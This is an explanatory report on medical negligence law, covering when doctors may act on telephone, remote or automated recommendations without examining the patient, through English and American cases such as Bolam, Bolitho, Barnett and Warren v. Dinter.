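# Relying on Remote or Automated Recommendations Without Direct Examination: When Is It Reasonable Oversight?

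## What courts and regulators mean by reasonable care

Professionals often act on cases they have not looked at themselves. A hospital doctor decides over the telephone whether a nurse's patient can wait until morning. A physician prescribes from an online questionnaire, an insurer's medical director signs a refusal that software prepared, and a lawyer files a brief with citations that a program supplied. Each has a recommendation, or at least someone's account of the facts. None has carried out a direct examination, which means looking at the patient, the file, the cited judgment or the code itself. The question is whether they may act on what they have.

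Negligence law has no general rule that a professional must examine every case, so professionals may often rely on a remote or automated recommendation. Courts apply the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the same circumstances. Sometimes that professional would have examined the case directly, and acting without doing so then falls short of the standard. Most of the law on this comes from medicine, as does most of the evidence about how such reliance goes wrong.

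It matters what the professional is relying on. Only the patient feels the symptoms, but patients can report only what they notice. The Supreme Court of Washington explained in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) that in one common form of glaucoma, pressure builds up in the eye and damages the optic nerve, usually with few symptoms until the loss of sight is extensive and permanent. No questionnaire would pick up the rising pressure. A report from another person, such as a ward nurse or a junior doctor, usually comes from someone with training who has seen the patient, and the listener can ask questions or request a second look. But the listener hears only what the reporter thought worth mentioning. A program may weigh the data better than a tired doctor would, but its output depends on what somebody entered. If nobody recorded that the patient was confused, the result won't take the confusion into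 account. Real cases mix these sources. For example, a physician who prescribes based on an automated interview relies on both the patient's account and the program's handling of it.

### The parts of negligence

Under American malpractice law, a patient who sues a doctor for deciding without an examination must prove that the doctor owed the patient a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury (Kaspar, 2014, *Legislating for a New Age in Medicine*). English courts consider much the same elements. The UK Supreme Court's summary of *Meadows v Khan* (2021) arranges them in a sequence of six questions, one of which is what risks of harm the duty covers. That question can matter a good deal to an adviser who answered one narrow query and never saw the rest of the case.

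A doctor's duty of care normally arises from a doctor-patient relationship. That relationship is obvious when a patient seeks treatment and a doctor provides it, but much less so when a doctor gives a colleague an opinion about someone the doctor will never meet. A doctor breaches the duty when their conduct falls below the standard of care.

People tend to overlook causation, because after a disaster it looks as though an examination would have helped. The Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) shows how a court analyses it. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with nobody aboard, because its attendant had left the evening before. Two men from a tug checked its mooring lines and adjusted them until they were satisfied. Minutes later the *Anna C* and other barges broke adrift. The *Anna C* ran against a tanker, whose propeller made a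 hole near the barge's bottom, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

The judges considered the losses from the collision and the sinking separately. The attendant's absence had not caused the collision, because the men who checked the lines would have ignored him. It had contributed to the sinking, because he would have gone below, found the damage and called the nearby tugs, which had pumps aboard. The barge's owner therefore recovered everything for the collision but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The same inquiry applies when a doctor does not examine a patient in person. It asks whether an examination would have found anything and whether anyone could then have acted on it in time.

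### The Bolam test

English courts take their usual test for breach of duty from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a 1957 decision of the Queen's Bench Division. John Bolam received electroconvulsive therapy for depression in August 1954. The doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, and the nurses beside him did not restrain his limbs. The convulsion drove the heads of both thigh bones through his hip sockets.

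A relaxant would have nearly eliminated the risk of fracture, but it carried some risk of death. The hospital's consultant could recall eight deaths after the therapy, at least five of them in patients who had received relaxants and one in a patient who had not. That count is weak evidence without the number of patients treated each way. Competent psychiatrists disagreed about which risk to run, and the jury did not have to decide who was right. Bolam's own expert, who by then used relaxants in every case, conceded that he could not call a practitioner substandard merely for leaving them out.

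The judge, McNair, told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors would have done something else. The jury found for the hospital.

McNair attached conditions to the test that short statements of it often omit. A doctor's personal belief in a technique is no defence unless he has reasonable grounds for it. He may not persist with an outdated technique, such as eighteenth-century surgery, against substantially the whole of informed opinion. The jury also had to judge conduct in 1954 by what was known then. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis. The test has also spread well beyond hospitals, and *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, an isurv case note for surveyors, describes it as the accepted test of professional negligence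 in all fields.

A doctor who advised by telephone without examining the patient is not in breach if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same on the same facts, even if many others would have visited the patient. Evidence that doctors often give telephone advice does little to help a defendant if none of them would have given it to a caller with the same symptoms.

Judges still apply the test and have declined to narrow it. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not offered anti-inflammatory drugs to a man with a history of chest pains, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after he left hospital. His family argued that the court should decide for itself which treatments were reasonable enough to mention. The court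 disagreed and held that the cardiologist needed only the support of a responsible body of medical opinion.

Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), however, courts rather than doctors decide which risks a patient should hear about, so a doctor who said as little about the risk of fractures as Bolam's did could no longer rely on professional practice alone. This matters for remote care too, because one risk of a remote consultation is that the doctor will miss something. Kaspar reports general agreement that patients should hear about the risks of telemedicine before they accept it.

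### Custom as evidence

American courts also treat the usual practice of a profession as strong evidence of reasonable care, but they keep the power to find that practice careless. The classic statement of that power is the Second Circuit's decision in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges north from Virginia lost two of the barges in a gale off New Jersey. If the tugs had received the radio forecasts, they would have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, as four other tows did. The radios on board were the crews' own and did not work, and the owner had neither supplied nor supervised them. *The T.J. Hooper*, Whitney's teaching brief on the case, quotes the finding that only one towing line equipped its tugs with radios.

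Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable. He wrote that what most people do is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and courts make the final decision. He did not need to go that far, since he also found no settled custom about radios.

The tug owner was at fault for failing to use a remote report. The sky looked fair to the crews, but the forecast was better than their own observation. Reasonable care can therefore require a professional to consult a remote source, just as it can require direct examination.

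*Helling v. Carey* applied Hand's reasoning to medicine. Barbara Helling had consulted two ophthalmologists on and off since 1959, mostly about her contact lenses. Neither measured her eye pressure until October 1968, when she was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Experts on both sides agreed that professional standards did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because glaucoma affected about one in 25,000 people in that age group. The Supreme Court of Washington held the doctors negligent as a matter of law. The test was simple, cheap and harmless and required no judgment, and the majority did not accept the profession's habit of omitting it as an excuse.

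Three judges agreed with the result but not the reasoning. They thought it illogical to say that doctors who had taken every precaution their profession prescribed had failed to take reasonable care, and they thought the court was coming close to strict liability, which means liability without fault. The majority itself called the case unique. It is an extreme example and a poor guide to what courts usually decide. Under the Bolam test, the ophthalmologists would very probably have won.

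American law has since moved some way in Helling's direction. According to Kaspar, some states compared a doctor with medical custom, but many by then asked what a reasonable physician would have done. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) describes a similar shift in the American Law Institute's restatement of malpractice law, which its members approved in 2024. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* summarises the new standard as "informed, but not determined" by custom, so juries can sometimes find that a customary practice falls short. The Institute is a private body whose text binds no state, and many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now. In most places, a defendant therefore has a good defence in saying that everyone in the field decides these cases without an examination, though few places treat that as a complete defence.

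### Courts, licensing bodies and regulators

A negligence claim requires an injury, so a court judges one decision after it has hurt someone. The injury alone does not prove carelessness. In Bolam, McNair reminded the jury that the Court of Appeal had warned against condemning as negligence what was only misadventure.

A licensing body, such as the General Medical Council in Britain or a state medical board in the United States, decides whether a professional may keep practising. It can act on a pattern of conduct before any patient is harmed. Regulators and legislatures set conditions that a professional or company must meet before offering a service. For example, Kaspar reports that Iowa, like many other states, required doctors to hold an Iowa licence before treating Iowa patients by telemedicine, and that by 2012 ten states had created special licences for out-of-state doctors.

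If a physician approves a thousand prescriptions from questionnaires without speaking to any of the patients, and all of them do well, no patient has a negligence claim to bring to court. The licensing body can still suspend the physician, and a regulator may have prohibited the arrangement from the start. Conversely, a physician can meet every condition set in advance and still be negligent toward one patient whose answers should have prompted an examination.

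Kaspar proposed combining the two systems. Iowa would follow Hawaii in judging telemedicine by a standard that allows for its diagnostic disadvantage, as long as physicians stayed within limits set by the legislature. Physicians who ignored those limits would remain liable. Doctors would know in advance what the law requires of them, but some patients whom an in-person examination would have saved would lose their claim. Kaspar accepted this for the sake of wider access to care.

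### When an examination is worth its cost

*Carroll Towing* also contains the best-known formula in negligence law. Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand offered the formula only to make the idea clearer. The Second Circuit held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless there was an excuse.

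A version for examinations needs one more term, because an examination helps only where the remote information would have missed the problem. Examine when

p × s × L > C

where p is the chance that the person has a serious condition, s is the share of such cases that only an examination would catch, L is the harm avoided by catching one, and C is the cost of examining. L and C have to be in the same units. This is an illustration in the spirit of Hand's formula, and courts do not compute it.

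Suppose a caller's symptoms carry a 2% chance of something serious (p), a telephone call would miss every serious case or mistake it for something minor, an examination would catch half of them (s = 50%), and catching one avoids harm worth 100,000 (L). The expected benefit of an examination is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 100,000 = 1,000. A visit costing 50 is worth it, and would be for any p above 0.1%. For a request to renew a mild skin cream, suppose p is 0.01%, s is 10% and L is 5,000. The expected benefit is then 0.05, a thousandth of the cost of the same visit.

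Helling's case falls between these. The disease gives so little warning that s is close to 1, and p is one in 25,000, so a pressure test is worthwhile if saving a patient's sight is worth more than 25,000 times the cost of the test. At 10 a test, that is 250,000, which does not seem absurd for a woman of 32. The judges did not make this calculation. They said that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. Taken literally, that argument would justify the test at almost any price.

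Better remote equipment lowers s. Kaspar opens with the example of a child in rural Iowa with an earache. Her school nurse connects her by video to a distant doctor, who can see inside the ear and so misses much less than a doctor who has only a questionnaire. Besides the fee, C for this child includes a long journey, a missed day of school and hours of a parent's time. For some patients it also includes the danger of the procedure itself, as with the relaxants at Friern.

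The hardest number to estimate is p, because the professional usually bases the estimate on the report whose reliability is in doubt. If a nurse leaves out the alarming symptom, or a program scores it as trivial, p looks small and the examination looks wasteful. Programs also create a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, which experiments with clinicians have measured. It can lead people to miss a problem that the program failed to flag, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite having the evidence against it in front of them.

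## Two English cases of hospital doctors who did not attend the patient

In two English cases, a nurse telephoned a hospital doctor about a patient and the doctor did not attend. Not attending was a breach of duty in both cases, but both families lost because neither could prove that an examination would have saved the patient.

### Barnett and the poisoned tea

On New Year's Day 1966, three night-watchmen at the Chelsea College of Science and Technology drank tea containing arsenic and began to vomit. They reached the casualty department of St Stephen's Hospital at about 8 am (Wiss-Carline, 2026, *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*). One of them told a nurse what had happened, and she telephoned the casualty officer, who was unwell himself. He did not see the men and told the nurse to send them home to their own doctors (PolyU, *Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management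 Committee*). Mr Barnett, one of the watchmen, went back to work and lay down. He became gravely ill and died before he reached the hospital again.

His widow sued. The Queen's Bench Division first held that the hospital owed him a duty even though no doctor had taken him on as a patient, because the casualty department was open and the men had come to it for help. The case summary *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* reports that the judge distinguished this from a casualty department that closes its doors, which would apparently have owed Barnett no duty.

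The court also found that the doctor had been negligent in refusing to see him. The doctor knew that three men who had drunk the same tea were all vomiting, but he could not tell from a nurse's summary over the telephone whether they had a passing stomach upset or something much worse. Sending the men to their own doctors left that question open until one of those doctors could see them.

Barnett's widow proved that the doctor was careless, but her claim failed on causation. London Law Map's *Barnett v Kensington and Chelsea Hospital Management Committee* (2013) uses the case to explain the "but for" test, which asks whether the claimant would have suffered the loss but for the defendant's negligence. The court found that if the hospital had admitted Barnett that morning, he would still have died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later.

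The two findings are consistent because they concern different points in time. A court judges breach by what the doctor could reasonably have expected at the time of the call, and most people who arrive at a hospital vomiting have a treatable illness. Causation depends on whether an examination would actually have helped this patient. In the earlier formula's terms, the chance of a serious illness easily justified an examination, but the harm it could have avoided turned out to be zero.

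### Bolitho and the three episodes

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* is a harder case, because doctors could have saved the patient. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, went into St Bartholomew's Hospital in London on 11 January 1984 with croup, an infection that narrows a child's airway. He went home on 15 January, but his parents were worried and brought him back the next day. A junior doctor, Keri Rodger, was concerned enough to arrange one-to-one nursing. Janet Horn was the senior registrar responsible for Patrick.

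Spencer (1998), in *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority*, a barrister's commentary on the decision, sets out what happened on 17 January:

- At about 12.40 pm Patrick turned white and made "awful" respiratory sounds. The experienced ward sister was so alarmed that she bypassed the junior doctor and called Horn directly. She told Horn that his colour had changed and that he sounded as if something was stuck in his throat. Horn said she would come as soon as possible, but she did not come. When the sister got back to Patrick he was pink and walking about.
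- At 2 pm it happened again. Horn told the sister that she was in her afternoon clinic and had asked Rodger to look at him. While they were still talking, a nurse came to say that he had recovered his colour. Rodger never arrived, because the batteries in her bleep were flat.
- At 2.30 pm Patrick became agitated and began to cry. While the nurses were calling the doctors he stopped breathing, and then his heart stopped.

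It took nine or ten minutes to restore his breathing and heartbeat, and by then he had catastrophic brain damage. He died before the litigation ended.

According to PolyU's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority 1997*, the health authority accepted that Horn had breached her duty by neither attending nor ensuring that someone else did. The courts therefore never had to decide whether asking a junior to go would have been enough if the bleep had worked.

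The remaining issue was causation. According to the expert evidence, only intubation before the third episode would have prevented the cardiac arrest. Intubation means passing a tube into the windpipe so that a machine can take over the breathing. Horn testified that if she had come at 2 pm she would not have intubated Patrick, and the trial judge believed her.

In the House of Lords' decision in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that she would have gone on to commit a second breach. Otherwise, any absent doctor could defeat a claim by testifying that she would have done nothing useful. The family could therefore win by proving either that Horn would have intubated Patrick or that she would have been negligent not to.

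The first is a question of fact about one doctor, so the Bolam test does not apply. The second is whether a responsible body of doctors would have left Patrick without a tube after two episodes. That question concerns the standard of care, so the Bolam test applies to the hypothetical decision just as it would to a real one.

The family's five experts all said that any competent doctor would have intubated him, at least after the second episode. The three defence experts said that intubation was not appropriate given the symptoms the nurses had described. One of the three, Dr Dinwiddie, a consultant in children's respiratory medicine at Great Ormond Street, impressed the judge most. Having more experts did not help the family, because the Bolam test does not depend on how many experts support each side.

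### When a court may reject expert opinion

The family's barrister, Brennan, argued that the defence experts' view made no sense, because Patrick had already had two frightening episodes, so a third was foreseeable and intubation was the safe course. The trial judge admitted that this argument appealed to him as a layman. But he thought that accepting it would mean substituting his own opinion for the doctors', and he found for the health authority.

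Brennan repeated the argument in the House of Lords, and Browne-Wilkinson agreed with part of it. Under his logical-analysis test, judges do not have to accept a body of professional opinion merely because distinguished people hold it. In the rare case where the opinion is "not capable of withstanding logical analysis", the judge may hold that it is neither reasonable nor responsible. Where the dispute is about risks and benefits, the judge must be satisfied that the experts compared the two and reached a defensible conclusion.

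The court found Dinwiddie's opinion logical. Intubating a two-year-old involves anaesthetising and ventilating him, which carries some risk of injury and death. Dinwiddie weighed that against the risk of total respiratory collapse, which he thought was small in a child who had recovered from both episodes within minutes. Other experts put the risk of collapse much higher, but that did not make his reasoning illogical. The family lost again, although the ruling gave judges the power to reject expert opinion.

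Under the two cases, a doctor can be in breach of duty simply by failing to see the patient or send somebody else. To recover damages, though, the patient must also show what the examination would have led to. That may depend on the patient's condition, as with Barnett's arsenic poisoning, or on what the absent doctor would or should have done at the bedside.

### Carelessness without compensation

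Many people will find these results unfair. Two doctors ignored calls they should have answered, two patients died, and the hospitals paid nothing. Other claims have failed for similar reasons, including two described in the Law Gazette. One, over an injection, failed because a test dose would not have revealed the danger in the time the doctor had. In the other, *Gregory v Pembrokeshire Health Authority* (1989), doctors had not offered a pregnant woman amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the baby. She received no compensation for the birth of a disabled child because the judge held that she would have taken her consultant's advice not to have the test.

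The usual defence of the rule is that damages exist to compensate for a loss. If the hospital had paid Mrs Barnett for her husband's death, it would have been paying for harm that the arsenic caused. The rule also leaves doctors with a reason to attend, since a doctor who takes a call about a vomiting patient cannot know that treatment would fail.

English courts ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. That test works well for Barnett, but less well where an examination would have given the patient a real but modest chance. Suppose prompt examination saves four in every ten patients with a condition, and ten patients die after doctors fail to attend them. Four would have lived, but because nobody can tell which four, all ten families lose their claims. Across many such cases, hospitals pay for much less harm than they cause.

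It also works badly for Bolitho, because Horn's breach left a gap in the evidence that counted against the family. Spencer points out that if she had come, she might have noticed something in Patrick's condition and treated him quite differently. The three defence experts had to rely on the nurses' descriptions because no doctor had examined him during those two hours.

Spencer proposed a presumption to correct this. He took it from *Armory v Delamirie*, an old case in which a chimney sweep asked a jeweller to value a jewel he had found, and the jeweller prised out the stone and kept it. The judge told the jury to assume that the missing stone was of the finest quality unless the jeweller produced it. Spencer argued that a court should likewise assume that an absent doctor would have found whatever pointed most strongly towards the treatment the patient needed, as long as that fits the known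 facts. He thought judges could do this without changing the law, because what the doctor would have done is a question of fact. He accepted that some claimants would end up better off than if the doctor had come, but thought this was fair given the original negligence.

The proposal is attractive, but it might not have won the case for the Bolithos. The boy was known to have been pink and walking about minutes after the first episode, and to have recovered just as fast from the second. Horn said she would not have intubated him. To conclude that she would have changed her mind, a court would have had to imagine quite a striking finding.

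Another reply to the objection is that a licensing body can discipline a careless doctor without proving causation. This partly answers the worry that careless doctors face no consequences, but a licensing body cannot award the family damages. Discipline also suits some failures better than others. The casualty officer in Barnett refused to see the patient, whereas Horn was running a clinic and had asked a colleague to go, who did not attend because of a flat battery. A licensing body might reasonably treat Horn's failure as a single lapse in a badly equipped hospital and take no action against her.

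### Later uses of the logical-analysis test

Judges still treat rejecting expert opinion as exceptional, but they sometimes do it. *Three lessons from ex-footballer's successful clinical negligence claim* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2026) describes a player who sued over an arthroscopy, a keyhole operation on a joint. He won even though the surgeon was pre-eminent in his field and a prominent expert forcefully defended the decision to operate. The article describes the judgment as a forceful reminder of Bolitho.

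A High Court judgment of May 2025 is closer to this report's subject because it concerned two general practitioners who did not examine a patient or arrange an examination. In *Philipa Hodgson v Dr Daniel Hammond & Anor*, Clarke (2025) found both negligent. Philipa Hodgson, then 25, had suffered abdominal pain and irregular bleeding for months. In August 2016 a hospital treated her for a kidney infection. A week after she went home, a GP named Dickwella spoke to her by phone at 7.25 pm. He noted that her urine test had been negative, the pain had persisted despite antibiotics and she had a vaginal discharge. He suspected a pelvic infection. She could not come in that night, so he booked a face-to-face appointment for the following Tuesday.

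Hammond saw her at that appointment. He felt her abdomen, which was soft and not tender, and wrote that she might have a resolving pelvic infection. He did not examine her pelvis. Six days later another GP, Dieleman, telephoned her with her blood results, noted that the pain was almost gone and ordered more blood tests for a month later. The patient had pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the womb, fallopian tubes or ovaries. In January 2017 a surgeon drained an abscess and removed her left fallopian tube. The causation experts agreed that with earlier diagnosis and treatment she would have recovered within two weeks.

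Hammond's expert, Dr Hampton, had agreed in writing before the trial that a pelvic examination is mandatory when a doctor is considering this disease. But he maintained that a responsible body of GPs would not have done one here, because Hodgson had no fever, her discharge had improved and she had been taking antibiotics. Clarke replied that these were reasons to doubt the diagnosis, but Hammond had already made it his working diagnosis. Hammond's notes were excellent and mentioned a possible CT scan but no pelvic examination, so she concluded that he had probably never considered one, and that no responsible body of GPs would support failing to consider it.

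This was enough to decide the claim against Hammond on the Bolam test. Clarke added, as a fallback, that even if she was wrong about that, this was the rare case in which expert opinion fails logical analysis. Temple Garden Chambers' *The Importance of Medical Investigations and Medico-legal Impartiality* (2026) summarises her reasons. The symptoms of the disease come and go, especially after antibiotics, so feeling better was no evidence that the infection was clearing. There were powerful reasons to examine the patient and few against. The chambers' note says that the case makes no new law, but the case does show why Clarke rejected Hampton's opinion when the court in *Bolitho* had accepted Dinwiddie's. Intubation could have killed Patrick Bolitho, so a doctor could rationally decide against it. A pelvic examination carried no comparable danger, and missing the disease could do permanent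 damage.

Hammond's side also made a causation argument much like the one that succeeded in Bolitho. It suggested that an examination might have found only mild tenderness, for which Hampton would not have prescribed antibiotics. The judge pointed out in court that one of the defendants' own specialists had also predicted a possible fullness beside the womb. Hampton promptly accepted that he would have treated such a fullness, and Hammond conceded the point. Clarke agreed with Hodgson's barrister that it would have been illogical to find pelvic tenderness in a patient with this history and ignore it.

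Dieleman had no memory of his call, but his witness statement described in some detail what he had been thinking. Clarke called that description a retrospective reconstruction and gave it no weight. Judges need the same scepticism in cases like Bolitho, where much depends on a doctor's account, years later, of what she would have done.

Under cross-examination, Dieleman agreed that a pelvic examination was easy to arrange and that more blood tests could not confirm or exclude the disease. He accepted that it had been illogical not to bring Hodgson in. His defence had stressed that he rang only to report test results, but he eventually conceded that he still had to act in her best interests on that call.

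## Advice by telephone from a doctor who never saw the patient

The doctors in Barnett and Bolitho worked for the hospital that the patient had come to, and the hospital owed the patient a duty of care. A doctor who takes a call at home or at another clinic may have no link to the patient apart from the call. American courts disagree about whether that doctor owes the patient a duty.

### Warren v. Dinter

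On 8 August 2014 Susan Warren, aged 54, went to the Essentia Health clinic in Hibbing, Minnesota, with abdominal pain, fever and chills. Sherry Simon, a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who may diagnose and treat patients), ordered tests, which showed a very high white blood cell count, high blood sugar and low sodium. Simon believed that Warren had an infection and needed to go into hospital, and wrote to Warren's employer to say that Warren would be there.

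Simon could not admit patients to the only local hospital, Fairview, which belonged to a different health system. She telephoned and reached Richard Dinter, one of three hospitalists on call. Hospitalists are doctors who care for patients in hospital, and Fairview's also decided whom to admit. The call lasted about ten minutes. In *Warren v. Dinter*, Lillehaug (2019), writing for the majority of the Minnesota Supreme Court, set out how differently the two remembered it:

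| | Simon's account | Dinter's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings she passed on | The abnormal test results and the symptoms | Only some of the test results |
| Timing | Early afternoon, after the urine results | Late morning or noon, with no mention of urine results |
| What she asked | To have Warren admitted | Whether Warren should be admitted |
| His answer on admission | Warren did not need it | "To what end?" |
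| The white cell count | She asked if diabetes could explain it, and he said it could | She asked only about the blood sugar, and he said it was probably type 2 diabetes |

They agreed that Dinter thought diabetes was the likely cause and had told Simon to get it under control and see Warren again on Monday. Simon still wanted Warren in hospital, so she went to Jan Baldwin, the physician she worked with at the clinic. Baldwin agreed that diabetes could raise the white cell count. Simon then prescribed drugs for diabetes and pain and sent Warren home. Three days later Warren's son found her dead of sepsis from an untreated staph infection.

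Two lower courts threw out the son's claim against Dinter because Dinter never had a doctor-patient relationship with Warren. The Supreme Court voted five to two to revive it. Under Lillehaug's test, a doctor acting in a professional capacity owes a duty to a person if it is reasonably foreseeable that the person will rely on what the doctor does and will suffer harm if the doctor falls below the standard of care. The test does not require a doctor-patient relationship.

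Lillehaug traced the rule to a 1919 Minnesota case in which a doctor wrongly told the parents of a girl with scarlet fever that she was no longer contagious. The parents fell ill. They were not his patients, but he must have known they would probably follow his advice. The same court later applied the idea to a lawyer who told a woman she had no case, and she then let the deadline for suing pass. Lillehaug conceded that most states require a doctor-patient relationship.

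Dinter argued that he had only given a colleague his thoughts as a courtesy. The majority replied that Simon did not know him and had already reached her own diagnosis. She called because Fairview's procedure required it, and by her account he used his authority to deny Warren admission to the only hospital in town. The majority also limited its decision to hospitalists who make admission decisions on medical grounds, so it does not cover a refusal because the hospital has no free beds.

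The court was deciding only whether the claim could go to trial, not whether Dinter was negligent, so it had to assume that Simon's version was true. The son's expert thought that Dinter had fallen below the standard of care and that Warren would very probably have survived in hospital. Dinter's expert disagreed on both points. If a jury accepted that she would have died anyway, the claim would fail on causation, as Mrs Barnett's did.

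### The dissent and the aftermath

Justice Anderson, joined by the Chief Justice, thought it unforeseeable that a trained professional would treat one short phone call as the final decision. Dinter had not seen Warren or her records and could not look them up. Simon herself testified that she had called the case confusing, partly because Warren had complained of breathing welding smoke at work. She had also told Dinter that the examination was essentially normal and that Warren had no fever, and had probably not mentioned Warren's bloated abdomen. Baldwin testified that sending a patient to the emergency room was always an option. She had done so herself the one time a hospitalist resisted admitting a patient.

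This is good evidence that Simon could have done more, but much weaker evidence that Dinter owed Warren nothing. The majority noted that experts on both sides accepted that hospitalists have a standard of care for admissions. It would be an odd standard if no hospitalist were legally obliged to meet it. One professional's mistake also does not normally excuse another's. And because Dinter's information was incomplete, he had reason to ask more questions before attributing the results to diabetes.

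Insurance Journal's *Minnesota Supreme Court Malpractice Ruling Has Doctors Concerned* (2019) reported that the ruling worried many doctors and lawyers. About a month after the decision, Star Tribune's *Minnesota Supreme Court ruling on malpractice causes stir in medical community* reported that the suit was due to return to the county court for trial. Essentia had already settled the son's separate claim over Simon and Baldwin.

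In *Torts*, a law review note on the case, Miller (2020) argued that such a broad foreseeability test could end informal consultation, in which one clinician asks another about a patient whom the second has not seen or taken on. The worry is understandable, because the test covers far more than hospital admissions, even though the majority limited its holding to them. But foreseeability has limits in Minnesota. In 2022, the same court held that harm to a patient's wife and children was unforeseeable as a matter of law (Hudson, 2022, *Smits v. Park Nicollet Health Services*).

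### Why most states protect informal advice

The usual American rule appears in the Illinois Appellate Court's *Reynolds v. Decatur Memorial Hospital* (1996). Kevin Reynolds, aged two, fell while jumping on a couch and gradually went limp. X-rays of his neck looked normal, and he had a fever. At 2.05 am Sharon Bonds, the paediatrician treating him, telephoned a surgeon, Thomas Fulbright, at home. Fulbright asked whether the boy's neck was stiff. Bonds did not know, so she checked and told him it was. He suggested a spinal tap to look for meningitis or a similar infection, and offered to come in if she wanted.

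Kevin was transferred the next day to another hospital, where doctors diagnosed a spinal cord injury. His family blamed the medical errors for his quadriplegia. They pointed to the first hospital's rules, which said a satisfactory consultation had to include an examination of the patient and the record. The court replied that such rules help to show whether a doctor met the standard of care, which matters only if the doctor owed the patient a duty. It held that Fulbright owed none because he had answered a colleague's question without charging a fee or taking Kevin on as a patient. The court said that imposing a duty for every such call would have "a chilling effect upon the practice of medicine", and that patients would suffer because their doctors could no longer ask for help.

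The Kansas Supreme Court followed Reynolds in 2001 in *Irvin v. Smith*, a harder case for the rule. Ashley Irvin, aged 12, had a shunt, a tube that drained excess fluid from her brain to her abdomen. She was having seizures, and her doctors suspected that the shunt had failed. Lindall Smith, who had admitted her to a hospital in Wichita, telephoned a child neurologist, Richard Gilmartin, in the evening. They agreed that Gilmartin would see her in the morning and help test the shunt. She deteriorated before the test and suffered permanent brain damage. The majority held that Gilmartin had no duty that night, since he had only discussed the case and agreed to come the next day.

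Lockett dissented in *Irvin Ex Rel. Irvin v. Smith*. He accepted that a doctor who merely offers a suggestion should be safe from suit, but he thought Gilmartin had gone further. Gilmartin had testified that he and Smith "jointly developed a plan", which delayed the test until morning. Lockett preferred the reasoning of an Arizona court in *Diggs v. Arizona Cardiologists* (2000). In that case, an emergency doctor consulted a cardiologist about a patient with severe chest pain, then sent the patient home, where he died of a heart attack three hours later. Only the cardiologist had the expertise to interpret the heart tests, and the emergency doctor had deferred to him. The court held that the cardiologist owed the patient a duty.

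Lockett's distinction addresses much of the worry that imposing a duty would discourage doctors from giving advice. Doctors could still exchange ideas freely, and an adviser would owe a duty only when the other doctor was plainly going to act on the advice without making an independent judgement. Owing a duty would not by itself make the adviser liable, and the adviser could often meet it by saying "I can't tell without seeing the child."

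Anderson replied to this in *Warren* that reliance is most foreseeable when the advice is most worth following, so the rule deters the best advice most. Neither he nor the Reynolds court cited any evidence that doctors had stopped taking calls. But two Kansas cases suggest that a doctor can sometimes avoid liability by giving no advice. In one, a family doctor returned a mother's evening call about her pregnant daughter's abdominal pain and told her that such pain was not unusual. The daughter had an ectopic pregnancy, which ruptured and killed her, and a jury found the doctor liable. In the other, an on-call neurosurgeon refused to come to the hospital and gave no opinion about a badly injured man. The neurosurgeon owed no duty because he had offered no medical help.

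*Curbside Consults in Clinical Medicine* (2022) confirms that most American jurisdictions still protect the informal adviser and, in light of Warren, examines whether that protection still serves patients.

### When a call is more than informal

Courts that keep the traditional rule have been narrowing what counts as informal. The Kansas Court of Appeals did so in *Miller v. Hutchinson Regional Medical Center* (Atcheson, 2023). A woman in her early forties came to an emergency room after about a minute of stroke-like symptoms. The emergency doctor, Li Jia, thought she had a complex migraine. He testified that he telephoned the on-call neurologist, James Isaac, who agreed with the diagnosis, and the hospital record suggested that Isaac saw no need for a CT scan. Isaac's recollection was that Jia had called only to arrange an appointment for the next day. The woman went home and had a disabling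 stroke.

The court found enough evidence for a jury to decide that Isaac had formed a doctor-patient relationship with the patient. He took the call under an arrangement that let him admit patients to the hospital in return. The patient and her husband had twice asked Jia to contact the neurologist, and they were still in the emergency room, so Isaac could have spoken to them or asked for more information. Jia told them what Isaac thought and wrote it in the chart. In *Irvin*, by contrast, Gilmartin was not on call, and Smith had chosen him for his expertise.

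Atcheson called the national law "a hodgepodge" and suggested asking whether an opinion was professional or casual. Oregon's courts consider local custom, what the patient could reasonably expect, which doctor knows more about the problem, and how far one has handed the decision to the other. These factors seem a better guide than whether the conversation took place by telephone.

Even the Illinois district that decided Reynolds has allowed a claim that looks much like Warren's. In the Illinois Appellate Court's *Blagden v. McMillin* (2023), an emergency doctor telephoned an on-call physician about a man who might need admission, and the hospital's bylaws gave the on-call physician that decision. The Illinois State Bar Association says the court found a question of fact about duty, but Illinois Lawyer Now's *Illinois rules telephone consultation created physician patient relationship* (2023)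 reports that the call itself created the relationship. Not all states take this approach. Anderson cited a 2018 Georgia decision that found no relationship between a patient and a hospitalist who only discussed the case with the treating doctors and refused admission.

### The clinician who receives the advice

Informal advisers escape liability because someone else is supposed to make the decision. In a Michigan case that the Kansas court cited, a doctor discussed a patient with a colleague several times and apparently went through the chart with him once. The adviser owed the patient no duty because the colleague was free to accept or reject his recommendations. For the same reason, the colleague would have difficulty defending himself by saying that he followed the advice.

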